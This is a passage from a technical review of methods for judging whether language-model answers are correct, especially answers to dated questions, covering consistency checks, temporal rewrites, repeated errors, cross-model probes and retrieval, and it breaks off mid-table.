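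They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, always taking the most probable words to remove randomness. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. When the researchers took the most common outcome across all wordings, GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA changed by 0.1 points, yet that outcome differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions. For 29.7%, at least two wordings led to different outcomes. Across all models and datasets, these two figures reached 23.3% and 47.6%.

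For the factual questions, an outcome here means correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong names count as the same outcome. A live system without an answer key would compare the names themselves, so it would detect more disagreement than these figures show.

Refusals can hide instability too. In one part of the study, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95.3% of the SimpleQA questions, which probably explains why its outcome changed for only 2.6% of the questions. A consistency check that counted two refusals as a match would make this model look very reliable.

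Paraphrases can therefore produce variety without random sampling. The same is presumably true of the temporal rewrites, and positioning in particular resembles a very mild paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues removed paraphrases that close to the original because they wanted real changes of wording. If bigger changes of wording make the model change more of its wrong answers, a developer who can make only one call might do better with a full paraphrase than with moving "in 2006" to the front of the question.

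### Consistent answers are often answers to easy questions

A consistency check can appear to work simply because easy questions get answers that are both stable and right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tried to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of consistency. It tested agents, which are models that use tools over several steps, in this case to search for documents and read them before answering. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

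Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they were consistent, and 41 to 65% of the time where they were inconsistent. Mehta then sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right on average. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when consistent.

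| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Much of the overall advantage disappears among questions of similar difficulty. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost none remains on the 132 easy questions, partly because the model got over 90% of them right whether it was consistent or not. The medium and hard groups have only 32 and 36 questions. The negative figures for hard questions come partly from strict marking, which rejected answers such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Under a different matching rule, all four hard-question figures were positive (9 to 16 points).

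Sorting by difficulty may also overcorrect. A model's own results help determine which questions count as easy for it, so the sorting removes some of the difference Mehta wanted to measure.

Consistency can still help someone decide whether to trust an answer, because people using a live system don't know in advance which questions are easy, and a consistency check can help identify them. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87 or 88% for three of the models, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but they then answered only 54 to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was about one point.

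Question difficulty matters a lot when combining checks, because resampling and time-based tests may both mostly detect easy questions. For example, most writing about Hemingway mentions his Nobel Prize, so a model will name it as his 1954 award however the program words the question.

### Information about time doesn't automatically help

Other researchers have added different kinds of time-based information to general confidence scores, with mixed results. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a question is evergreen, meaning that its answer doesn't change. For example, "Who painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling?" is evergreen, but "Who is the president of France?" is not. They used the classifier's output to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct on 500 questions from each of six datasets.

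On its own, the evergreen score was no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Adding it to five existing scores, including one that measures word overlap between repeated replies, raised AUROC in 17 of the 30 combinations of score and dataset, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 6. The average gain was less than 0.01 and came entirely from one dataset. Across the other five datasets, AUROC fell slightly on average.

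The classifier was good at recognizing evergreen questions, so poor recognition doesn't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that its score depends only on the question, and a model can easily be wrong about a fact that never changes. The temporal tests do take the model's answers into account.

Knowing how long a fact usually stays true can help with the narrower problem of outdated answers. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) lowered a model's confidence according to how quickly each kind of fact tends to go out of date. This improved calibration more than lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount. The method helps with answers that used to be right, but not when a model gives the wrong answer for a past year such as 2006.

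Chronofy measures time in yet another way, by asking how fresh the evidence is. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, built it for systems that retrieve documents before answering. Each piece of evidence gets a validity of

q · e^(−β · age),

where q is the reliability of the source and β sets how quickly that type of fact goes stale. The system then scores a chain of reasoning by its least valid piece of evidence. On 897 questions about news, with Gemini 2.5 Flash giving the answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance. The model's own stated confidence had 0.556.

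Syed and colleagues report that the score flagged 84 of the 341 answers that were wrong despite high confidence, or 24.6%. But it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so random flagging at the same rate would have caught more of these errors. They suggest that the score had little room to help because every passage in the benchmark was already relevant to its question. Chronofy doesn't compare answers, so its failure isn't evidence against the temporal tests. It does show that a score can measure something real about time without indicating whether an answer is right.

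### What rewriting the date could add

The best argument for a temporal test is that it can detect a model that ignores the year, as Mistral-7B seemed to when it named Nawaz Sharif for every year. If the year doesn't affect the model's answer, repeating the question about 1995 will probably produce Sharif again. Paraphrasing the question or adding an irrelevant sentence probably will too, because the model can still ignore the year.

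The model would probably also answer "Sharif" after positioning, relativization and removal, since an answer that doesn't depend on the year shouldn't change when the year is moved, made relative or removed.

Reversal is the most likely of the four to expose the error, because the model may give the correct dates for Sharif's terms, none of which includes 1995. General checks can't easily do this, because they never include a question about dates. MetaQA comes closest, since it would prompt the model to verify a statement that places Sharif in office in 1995.

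Relativization could add something different by catching a model that links the digits "1995" to an answer without placing either on a timeline. Wallat and colleagues calculated the relative dates from each model's own answer to "What year do we have?" and checked that the models could say which year was five years ago. Most of the lost answers are therefore unlikely to be explained by a model having the wrong present year or being unable to subtract.

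The problem is that these tests change many right answers, up to half for relativization and about two thirds for reversal. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and different questions, adding a few words at the start of the answer changed only 10 to 17% of right answers.

Researchers would need dated questions with known answers, and the same number of model calls for each method, to find out whether the temporal tests add anything. SimpleQA already contains some such questions, including the one about Rosalía's 2019 EP. The most informative cases would be questions that the model answers the same way every time, because resampling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

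Suppose 60 of 100 such answers are right. If 30 of the right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones pass the reversal test, a pass raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 79%, and a failure lowers it to 48%. The test would then catch errors that repetition can't. If half of the wrong answers pass too, the chance stays at 60% whether an answer passes or fails, so the extra call adds no information.

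## What happens when the model is consistently wrong?

The 40 wrong answers in that example are self-consistent errors, which the model repeats each time it gets the same question. Any check that treats agreement as a sign of correctness will rate them highly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these errors are and how well existing methods detect them.

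### How common repeated errors are

The researchers had a model answer each question with its most probable words, then compared the answer with an answer key. Whenever the answer was wrong, they asked the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. Call the original answer r₀ and the new ones r₁ to r₁₅. The error is self-consistent if r₀ is wrong and

r₀ ≡ r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅,

where ≡ means that two answers imply each other. If even one of the 15 differs, the error counts as inconsistent.

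Requiring all 15 samples to match lowers the count by leaving out some very stable errors. If a model has a 95% chance of repeating a wrong answer each time, all 15 samples will match only 46% of the time. The low temperature raises the count because it makes the most likely answer even more likely. If a model chooses between two names with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the first name's probability rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5.

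The experiment tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. All nine came out in 2024, so the counts could differ for current models.

If the pattern holds, agreement checks help less as models improve. Suppose a small model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones. A check that removed every inconsistent error and no correct answers would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 83%. Now suppose a larger model answers 800 correctly and makes 100 errors of each kind. The same check would raise its share only from 80% to 89%, and half of its errors would remain.

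Tan and colleagues then tested four detection methods on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of wrong answers. The table shows each method's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
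| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy does so badly on self-consistent errors largely because it measures disagreement between samples, and the researchers kept only wrong answers whose samples all agreed. An AUROC just below 0.5 means that right answers varied slightly more than these wrong ones. For instance, if every self-consistent error and 92% of the right answers had a semantic entropy of zero, the AUROC would be 0.46.

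The probe's 0.79 is more encouraging because it suggests that the model's internal activity contains information about these errors that its repeated answers don't. But the figure falls to 0.73 when the probe is trained on trivia questions and tested on science questions.

Tan and colleagues don't settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest the errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later supervised training. For questions about time, we can be more specific about the cause.

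### Three ways time can produce a stable error

One consistent error is present bias, where a model answers a question about the past with what is true now. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) introduces ChronoScope, a benchmark for studying this bias that contains about 1.47 million short sequences of questions generated from Wikidata. The first question in a sequence names a year, and many of the later ones leave it out. For example, "In 2012, who was the UK Prime Minister?" is followed by "Who was the deputy prime minister at that time?"

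The researchers counted how often a model gave the 2025 answer to a question whose historical answer was different. In one setting, they put the correct answers to the earlier questions into the conversation, so that an early mistake couldn't mislead the model. Even then, GPT-4 gave the 2025 answer 16% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 20% and GPT-3.5 23%. The six open-weight models did so 2 to 8% of the time.

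The three proprietary models were also more accurate overall. Atri and colleagues suggest that a stronger memory of current facts makes those facts harder to override. Another, simpler reason may be that a model has to know the present-day answer before it can give it by mistake, and a weaker model may know neither that answer nor the correct one.

When given only the follow-up question, without the conversation, the three proprietary models gave the present-day answer 29 to 35% of the time. This is hard to call an error, because an undated question may well be about the present. But the setup resembles the removal test, which deletes the date from the question. The result suggests that if a model already gives today's answer to the dated question, it is likely to give the same answer after the date is deleted.

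Rewording the sequences didn't remove the bias. After GPT-5 paraphrased 10,000 of them, most models gave present-day answers at a similar rate. With correct context, Qwen-3-4B's rate rose from 14% to 20%.

Some of the ChronoScope figures are inconsistent with each other, so the exact rates may be unreliable. With correct context, Qwen-2.5-7B answers the final question correctly 38.7% of the time overall, yet at least 48% of the time at every sequence length from two to six, which together cover almost the whole dataset. The two sets of figures may come from different samples. The study also provides little evidence on how often models show present bias when the question itself contains the year, the case that the temporal tests cover.

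A model can also give the same famous name for every year, as Mistral-7B did with Nawaz Sharif. This differs from present bias, since Sharif last left office in 2017. A plausible explanation is that the year has little influence on the answer, so the model gives the name it most strongly associates with the office.

The third source is a fact that changed after the model's training data ended. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this with German law in *Asking For An Old Friend*. One of their questions concerns a tenant who, in February 2025, emails an objection to a notice of termination. The objection is valid because the law has accepted any readable text since January 1, 2025. Before then, the tenant had to send a signed letter.

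They wrote 115 questions of this kind about amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024. Without outside help, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of them. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would have done about as well or better. The old law often leads to the opposite verdict, so a model that applies it will often be wrong, and for the same reason each time. GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and got 24% of the outcomes right.

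### When both versions get the same wrong answer

None of these studies ran the four temporal tests, but *Temporal Referential Consistency* does something similar with pairs of questions that refer to the same moment in different ways. One question asks which employer the historian Jaroslav Pelikan worked for right before January 1949. The other asks which one he worked for right before Concordia Seminary, which he joined that month. The answer to both is Valparaiso University.

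The benchmark measures how often the two answers are identical and how often they are both identical and correct. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that identical answers are correct, which is what a user would want to know.

| Model | Right on the dated question | Answers agree | Answers agree and are right | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B, simple examples in the prompt | 0.65% | 38.8% | 0.23% | 0.6% |
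| Llama 3.1 8B, worked examples in the prompt | 13.5% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning | 16.9% | 42.6% | 13.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked examples in the prompt | 36.4% | 42.2% | 29.0% | 69% |

Bloomz, an older multilingual model, gave matching answers more often than Llama did before fine-tuning, but its matching answers were no more likely to be right than its other answers. About 0.6% were right in either case. When the prompt contained worked examples of reasoning, only 12.4% of Bloomz's answer pairs matched, but 20% of the matching answers were right.

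For Llama and Gemini, agreement was evidence that an answer was correct. When Llama was given worked examples, answers that agreed were more than three times as likely to be right as its average answer to a dated question.

The fine-tuning trained Llama on both versions of each question, along with written reasoning that connects the date to the event. It raised agreement by 19 percentage points, but agreement on correct answers by only 3. Pairs that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12.9% to 29.0% of the total.

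These figures also give the pass rate for wrong answers, which Wallat and colleagues didn't report for their tests. Before fine-tuning, Llama repeated 15% of its wrong answers to the dated question when the question used the event instead. After fine-tuning, it repeated 35%. The pass rate for right answers rose only from 77% to 81%. A developer who fitted a classifier before the fine-tuning and kept using it afterwards would have greatly overestimated the chance that matching answers were correct.

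### Sharif in 1995

Suppose again that a model names Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1995, when Benazir Bhutto held the office. This is a hypothetical example of how such a model would respond to the tests, not a measured result.

If the year has no effect on the model's answer, the model will answer Sharif in the repetition, positioning, relativization and removal tests. A system that counted agreement would then show the user a wrong answer with high confidence.

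Reversal has a better chance of catching the error, because a model that knows Sharif's career will give three terms, 1990–93, 1997–99 and 2013–17, none of which includes 1995.

The program has to check each term in the reply separately, though. If it extracts only the first and last years, it gets 1990 to 2017, which includes 1995, and the wrong answer passes. The model also has to give the correct dates. If it mistakenly merges two terms and replies "from 1990 to 1999", the wrong answer passes again.

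Models often know a name without knowing the dates that go with it. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on current facts and the relevant dates. On questions built from Wikipedia data, the models named the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but got both the answer and the dates right only 35.2% of the time. So about 38% of the right answers came with a wrong date. Not all of these would fail reversal, because the year in the question only has to fall within the period the model gives. But a model will sometimes fail reversal because it has the dates wrong, even though it has the name right.

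Asking about other years can also expose the error, as it did with Mistral-7B. Neighboring years alone aren't enough, since Sharif held office in both 1991 and 1992. The program should also ask about distant years, and it needs a rough estimate of how long people usually stay in such a post.

A model that always names Sharif will be right for about 22% of the years from 1970 to 2024, because he was in office for at least part of 12 of those 55 years. That rate is low enough to justify looking the answer up, but it doesn't justify treating every such answer as false.

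A program could also check the answer against the model's knowledge of the alternatives, by asking for a list of Pakistan's prime ministers with their dates and seeing who appears for 1995. If the list has Bhutto from 1993 to 1996, it contradicts the first answer, because only one person can hold the post at a time. This check takes one extra call, the same as reversal, and it suggests a replacement answer as well as giving a warning. There seems to be no strong reason to leave it out of a test suite, but its error rate is unknown.

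### Imran Khan in 2023

Suppose the model's training data ends in January 2022, when Imran Khan was prime minister of Pakistan, and a user asks who held the office in 2023. The model answers "Imran Khan", but he lost the post in April 2022.

This model uses the year properly. It correctly names Sharif for 2016, Bhutto for 1995 and Khan for 2019, but its training data doesn't include the news that Khan left.

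Positioning gives Khan again. For relativization, the program writes "3 years ago". If the prompt doesn't contain the current date, the model may assume the year is 2022 and answer for 2019. Khan was in office then too, so the answer still matches. Removal may well produce Khan, as the most recent prime minister the model has learned about. For reversal, the question becomes when Khan was prime minister, and the model replies "since August 2018". The program has to treat that period as ongoing, so 2023 falls within it. Asking about distant years doesn't reveal the error either, because the model's answers change when they should.

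If a developer knows when the training data ends, one simple defense is to have the program compare that date with the year in the question and look up anything later. The program should probably also look up events from the last months before the cutoff, since the training data may contain little text about them.

This defense doesn't help when the model has learned a fact incorrectly, such as dating *Forrest Gump*'s 1995 Oscar wins to 1994. The film came out in 1994, so a lot of text links it to that year. A wrong date like this can pass the same tests, no matter how recent the training data is.

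The table shows which checks should expose which errors. Only the entry marked "measured" is based on an experiment, which Tan and colleagues ran. The other entries are inferences that assume the model makes the error every time.

| Error | Repeating the question | Positioning or relativization | Removal | Reversal | Distant years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable guess | Often exposed (measured) | Often exposed | Often exposed | Often exposed | Unclear |
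| One name for every year | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed if the model knows the dates | Exposed |
| Present-day answer for a past year | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed if the model knows the dates | Exposed |
| Fact that changed after training | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong date learned in training | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Usually missed |

Positioning and relativization are listed as useful checks only in the first row, which repeating the question already covers. For stable errors, nearly all the value of a temporal test suite comes from reversal and from distant years. Distant years aren't among the four query-only tests.

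### Asking a second model

A model that repeats an error can't easily correct itself, but another model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

That figure doesn't necessarily conflict with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which one pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose one model repeats wrong answers to 100 questions. A second model gets 80 of those right and gives the same wrong answer as the first to 10 of the other 20. The shared errors are 10% of the first model's repeated errors, but 50% of the questions that both models get wrong. The first percentage can be low simply because the second model is better.

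The first kind of figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Take 100 answers that a model always repeats, of which 60 are right. Suppose a second model gives the same answer in 54 of the 60 right cases and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. An answer that both models give has a 93% chance of being right, and one on which they differ has a 14% chance. If the second model instead shares 20 of the 40 errors, an answer that both give has only a 73% chance of being right.

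The 9.6% comes from one pair of models and counts only errors that the second model also repeats in every sample. A single answer from Llama might match Qwen's error more often than that. Newer models may also share more errors. The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues used as judges, for example, had quite strongly correlated errors.

Models could be especially likely to share errors about time. Two models whose training data ends before April 2022 will both name Imran Khan as Pakistan's prime minister in 2023, even if different companies built them. Two models that learned from the same web pages may both give the wrong year for *Forrest Gump*. For questions that depend on a date, it makes sense to choose a second model with more recent training data, even if it isn't the strongest one available.

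Tan and colleagues also built a detector that combines two models without asking the second one to answer. They call it a cross-model probe. The second model reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses its internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. A second classifier does the same with the first model's activity. If s₁ and s₂ are the two error scores, the combined score is

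(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer sets using labeled answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When the classifiers were trained on a different dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. In all 16 comparisons on self-consistent errors, the combined score beat the ordinary probe by 0.01 to 0.10.

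When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 1, which ignores the small model's own activity entirely. With Llama 3.1 70B as the checker, it was 0.85. In these cases, the gain comes mostly from using a stronger model to judge the answer. A developer could have the stronger model answer the question instead, but writing an answer takes more computation than reading a finished one once.

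A weaker checker can also help, though less. Using Llama 3.2 3B as the checker raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.825 to 0.845. None of these experiments analyzed questions about time separately.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieving a list of prime ministers would settle both the Sharif case and the Khan case. Retrieval works well when the text comes from the right time, but can fail badly when it doesn't.

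Prior and colleagues compared ordinary web search with a collection of German laws that stores every version of each provision. To search the collection, a program finds the date of the events in the question, discards every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date, and then selects provisions from the rest for the model to read. On the 115 questions about recent amendments, GPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right on its own, 47% with web search and 83% with the date-filtered collection.

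They also wrote questions about events that happened before an amendment, where the old law is the correct one. GPT-5.2 got 50% of the simpler questions right alone, 47% with web search, and 73% with date filtering. With web search, the models scored 20 to 24 points lower on cases from before late October 2014 than on later ones. Search engines tend to favor current pages, which biases the retrieved text toward the present. A system that looks up "prime minister of Pakistan" to check an answer about 1995 could have the same problem.

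Kim and colleagues also saw mixed results when they gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia and asked questions such as who led the host country during a particular Olympics. Accuracy rose for four models and fell for the other four, with GPT-4 dropping from 67% to 35%. The retrieved passages were often about the right subject but the wrong time.

Even when a model has the right page, the page's dates can mislead it. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. They asked the models for his team on July 16, 2025, when the newer version was already available.

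Each version carried the date of its last edit and a collection date, which records when a system fetched the copy and does not indicate which version is more recent. The researchers gave one version a collection date of July 16 and the other July 17, then swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, giving the matching date to the older version lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer.

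Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. On a separate set of 128 pages, the models still lost 38 to 51 points. The effect was much smaller when the collection dates were far from the date in the question. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost at most 2.3 points on those same pages.

An error like this would probably look very consistent. If the system fetches the same two pages with the same dates for every version of the question, the same evidence can lead the model to choose the wrong page each time. Temporal tests run on top of retrieval therefore don't check the retrieval itself.

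The better approach is to choose the page version before giving it to the model. When Oh and colleagues gave models only the latest version available on the date in the question, accuracy on questions about the earlier date was 15 to 31 points higher than when the models were given both versions without collection dates. A fixed rule chooses the version more reliably than the open-weight models do, but the program must have the date the question is about.

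### Predicting which answers will change

Looking up every answer takes time and money, so some systems are designed to predict which questions need it. The classifier from Pletenev and colleagues does this fairly well by identifying evergreen questions, whose answers stay the same over time. Its F1 score was 0.906 across seven languages, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 on the same task. Whether a question was evergreen also predicted whether GPT-4o searched the web, with a correlation of at least 0.66, while no measure of the model's uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36.

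But this kind of classifier predicts whether an answer will change, which would not help in the Sharif case. The answer to who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1995 will never change, so a perfect classifier would mark the question as stable and the system would skip the lookup. The same is true of the question for 2023, now that the year is over. For questions about a specific year, comparing that year with the end of the training data is more useful than predicting change.

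Change prediction, which estimates how soon an answer is likely to go out of date, suits questions about the present, such as who the prime minister is today. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, tested six models on sorting questions into 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and was within one class 79% of the time.

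Some questions change class depending on context. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, then stays the same until the next Games. Given two contexts that called for different classes, Gemma got both right only 14.8% of the time. People agreed with the dataset's labels 76% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Still, a system that relies on these predictions will skip some lookups it needs.

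A more promising use is to clean the labels that all these experiments depend on. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the recorded answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks against current information from the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% were out of date. One benchmark still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would be marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving an up-to-date answer on 17 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

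Their lookups were right about 90% of the time, so some of the answers they called outdated were probably still correct. But outdated answers can inflate counts of self-consistent errors, because a model that has learned the new answer will repeat it in every sample and be marked wrong each time. TriviaQA, one of the two datasets that Tan and colleagues used, is among the benchmarks with outdated answers. The effect on Tan and colleagues' totals is probably small, because Pletenev and colleagues classed only 6% of a TriviaQA sample as changeable. It would be larger for a benchmark about current events.

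### Building questions from a database

To measure how many stable errors the tests miss, a developer needs questions with reliable answers, and a database of dated facts can supply many of them. Kim and colleagues start from rules about which facts have a single answer at any moment. In a table of political leaders, for example, the country and the role together determine the name, though the name can change over time. Their program writes database queries with different time conditions, and a language model turns each query into an ordinary question. One question asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before May 1, 2019. The database returns Michel Temer, whose term ended on January 1.

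Some of the questions have no answer because nobody in the table meets the condition. These questions help expose a model that always supplies a name. For example, Mistral-7B answered "Sharif" for Pakistan in 1970, when the post was vacant. Even with the relevant rows of the table in the prompt, Mixtral-8x7B recognized only 7.8% of such cases, while GPT-4o recognized 62.4%.

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents Drowzee, a tool that extracts dated facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses logical rules about time to derive new facts from them. One of its questions is whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between the first and third year after 2000.

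Drowzee works out the answer in general before applying it to 2000. If a series runs from year s to year e, it airs at some point between one and three years after year t whenever

s − 3 ≤ t ≤ e − 1.

*Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, so t has to be between 2002 and 2007. The year 2000 is outside that range, so the answer is no. Claude 3.5 correctly stated that the series premiered in December 2005 but still answered yes, so the error was in its reasoning. Across nine models, Li and colleagues found errors in 16.7 to 39.2% of the cases that involved reasoning about time.

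These tools are mostly useful before release. If the database contains the fact a user wants, the system should return it and skip the tests. But a developer can generate a few thousand questions about the kinds of facts users ask about, run the temporal tests on the model's answers, and count how many wrong answers pass every test. That count gives the share of errors that the tests can't detect, which limits how much confidence a perfect score can justify.

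The database has to be current, though. If nobody has updated it since January 2022, it will show Imran Khan's term as still running, and the developer would count the model's outdated answer of "Imran Khan" for 2023 as correct.

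## Does making a model more consistent make it more correct?

A developer who has counted the wrong answers that pass every test will probably want to reduce them as well as flag them. So far, the tests have only been used to signal whether an answer is likely to be correct, by comparing the model's answers without changing the question or the model. But a developer can also use the results to rewrite users' questions into forms the model handles better, or optimize the system until it passes the tests. Optimizing is riskier, because agreement is evidence of correctness only while right answers agree more often than wrong ones, and optimizing for agreement can change that.

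### Rewriting the question

Wallat and colleagues tried rewriting on 1,000 news questions they hadn't used before. They deleted the year from each question, then restored it first as a relative date, then as a year at the end, and finally at the front. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Form of the question | Command R+ | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4 | Average gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
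| No date | 30.0 | 20.6 | 27.8 | |
| Relative date | 31.9 | 27.4 | 32.3 | 18.5% |
| Year at the end | 39.2 | 35.7 | 42.2 | 28.0% |
| Year at the front | 40.9 | 35.5 | 43.5 | 2.3% |

The gains are relative, so they multiply to give 1.185 × 1.280 × 1.023 ≈ 1.55, which is the basis for the paper's claim that rewriting improves performance by up to 55%. But the comparison starts from questions with no date. If a question already includes the year, such as which team Corradi played for in 2006, only the last step remains, and it adds less than one percentage point on average.

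Even that small gain is uncertain, since Gemma's score fell slightly. If moving the year switched a tenth of a model's answers between right and wrong, chance could shift its score by about two points either way. But all six models gained a little in the larger positioning test, so there may be a small real benefit.

Replacing a relative date with a year is more useful. It raised scores by 7 to 10 points, and a program that knows today's date can do it automatically, for instance by changing "20 years ago" to "in 2006". Undated questions are harder to fix. The researchers could restore the missing year because they had deleted it themselves, but a live system would have to guess whether "Who was prime minister of Pakistan?" refers to 1995 or 2016.

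Rewriting the question doesn't make the model more consistent, because it would still answer the two forms differently. The program just avoids the form the model answers less accurately, and the researchers needed an answer key to find out which form that was. Voting across many forms isn't a safe substitute, since wrong answers to bad rewordings can outvote a correct answer to the original. Voting over paraphrases lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on science questions.

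### Forecasts that have to add up

Forecasting is useful for studying optimization for consistency, because nobody can look up the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether those probabilities were consistent with one another.

Let F(P) be the probability that a forecaster gives to event P. The negation check requires

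F(P) + F(not P) = 1.

A forecaster that gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it fails. The conditional check involves two events:

F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an early election, and a 50% chance that the opposition wins if one is held. To be consistent, it must give a 30% chance to an early election that the opposition wins. If it gives 40%, at least one of the three numbers has to change.

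The researchers measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts in a market whose prices move with each trade. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a guaranteed profit of about 0.01, the researchers' cut-off for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give about 0.06. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the bettor profits more from errors near 0 or 100%.

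The study tested up to 15 forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. It compared each forecaster's consistency violations with that forecaster's Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
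|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.5 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the −0.36 shows only that consistency on negation was a weak signal on those questions, not that it is bad. The 0.92 is probably somewhat inflated, since it is the highest of 40 correlations (ten checks, two ways of scoring and two sets of questions). But the conditional check did well on both sets. It also predicted forecasting accuracy better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

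One likely reason is that the conditional check is harder to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question. That strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of a forecaster's predictions to trust. They also don't show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate, because better models may be both more consistent and more accurate.

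### Removing the contradictions

To test this, Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions. It gets the model's probabilities for an event and its negation, then replaces them with the consistent pair that gives the bettor the largest guaranteed profit. For example, 50% and 60% become 45% and 55%. The program generates a new negation for each question it receives, so one round doesn't guarantee consistency. They therefore repeated the correction up to four times. Using all ten checks would have taken 49 calls per question for one round and almost six million for four, so they corrected for only three.

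One of these, the expected-evidence check, requires the forecast for P to equal the average of the forecasts for P with and without a related event Q, weighted by how likely Q is. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the news questions after four rounds of correction. Lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Original | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for expected evidence |
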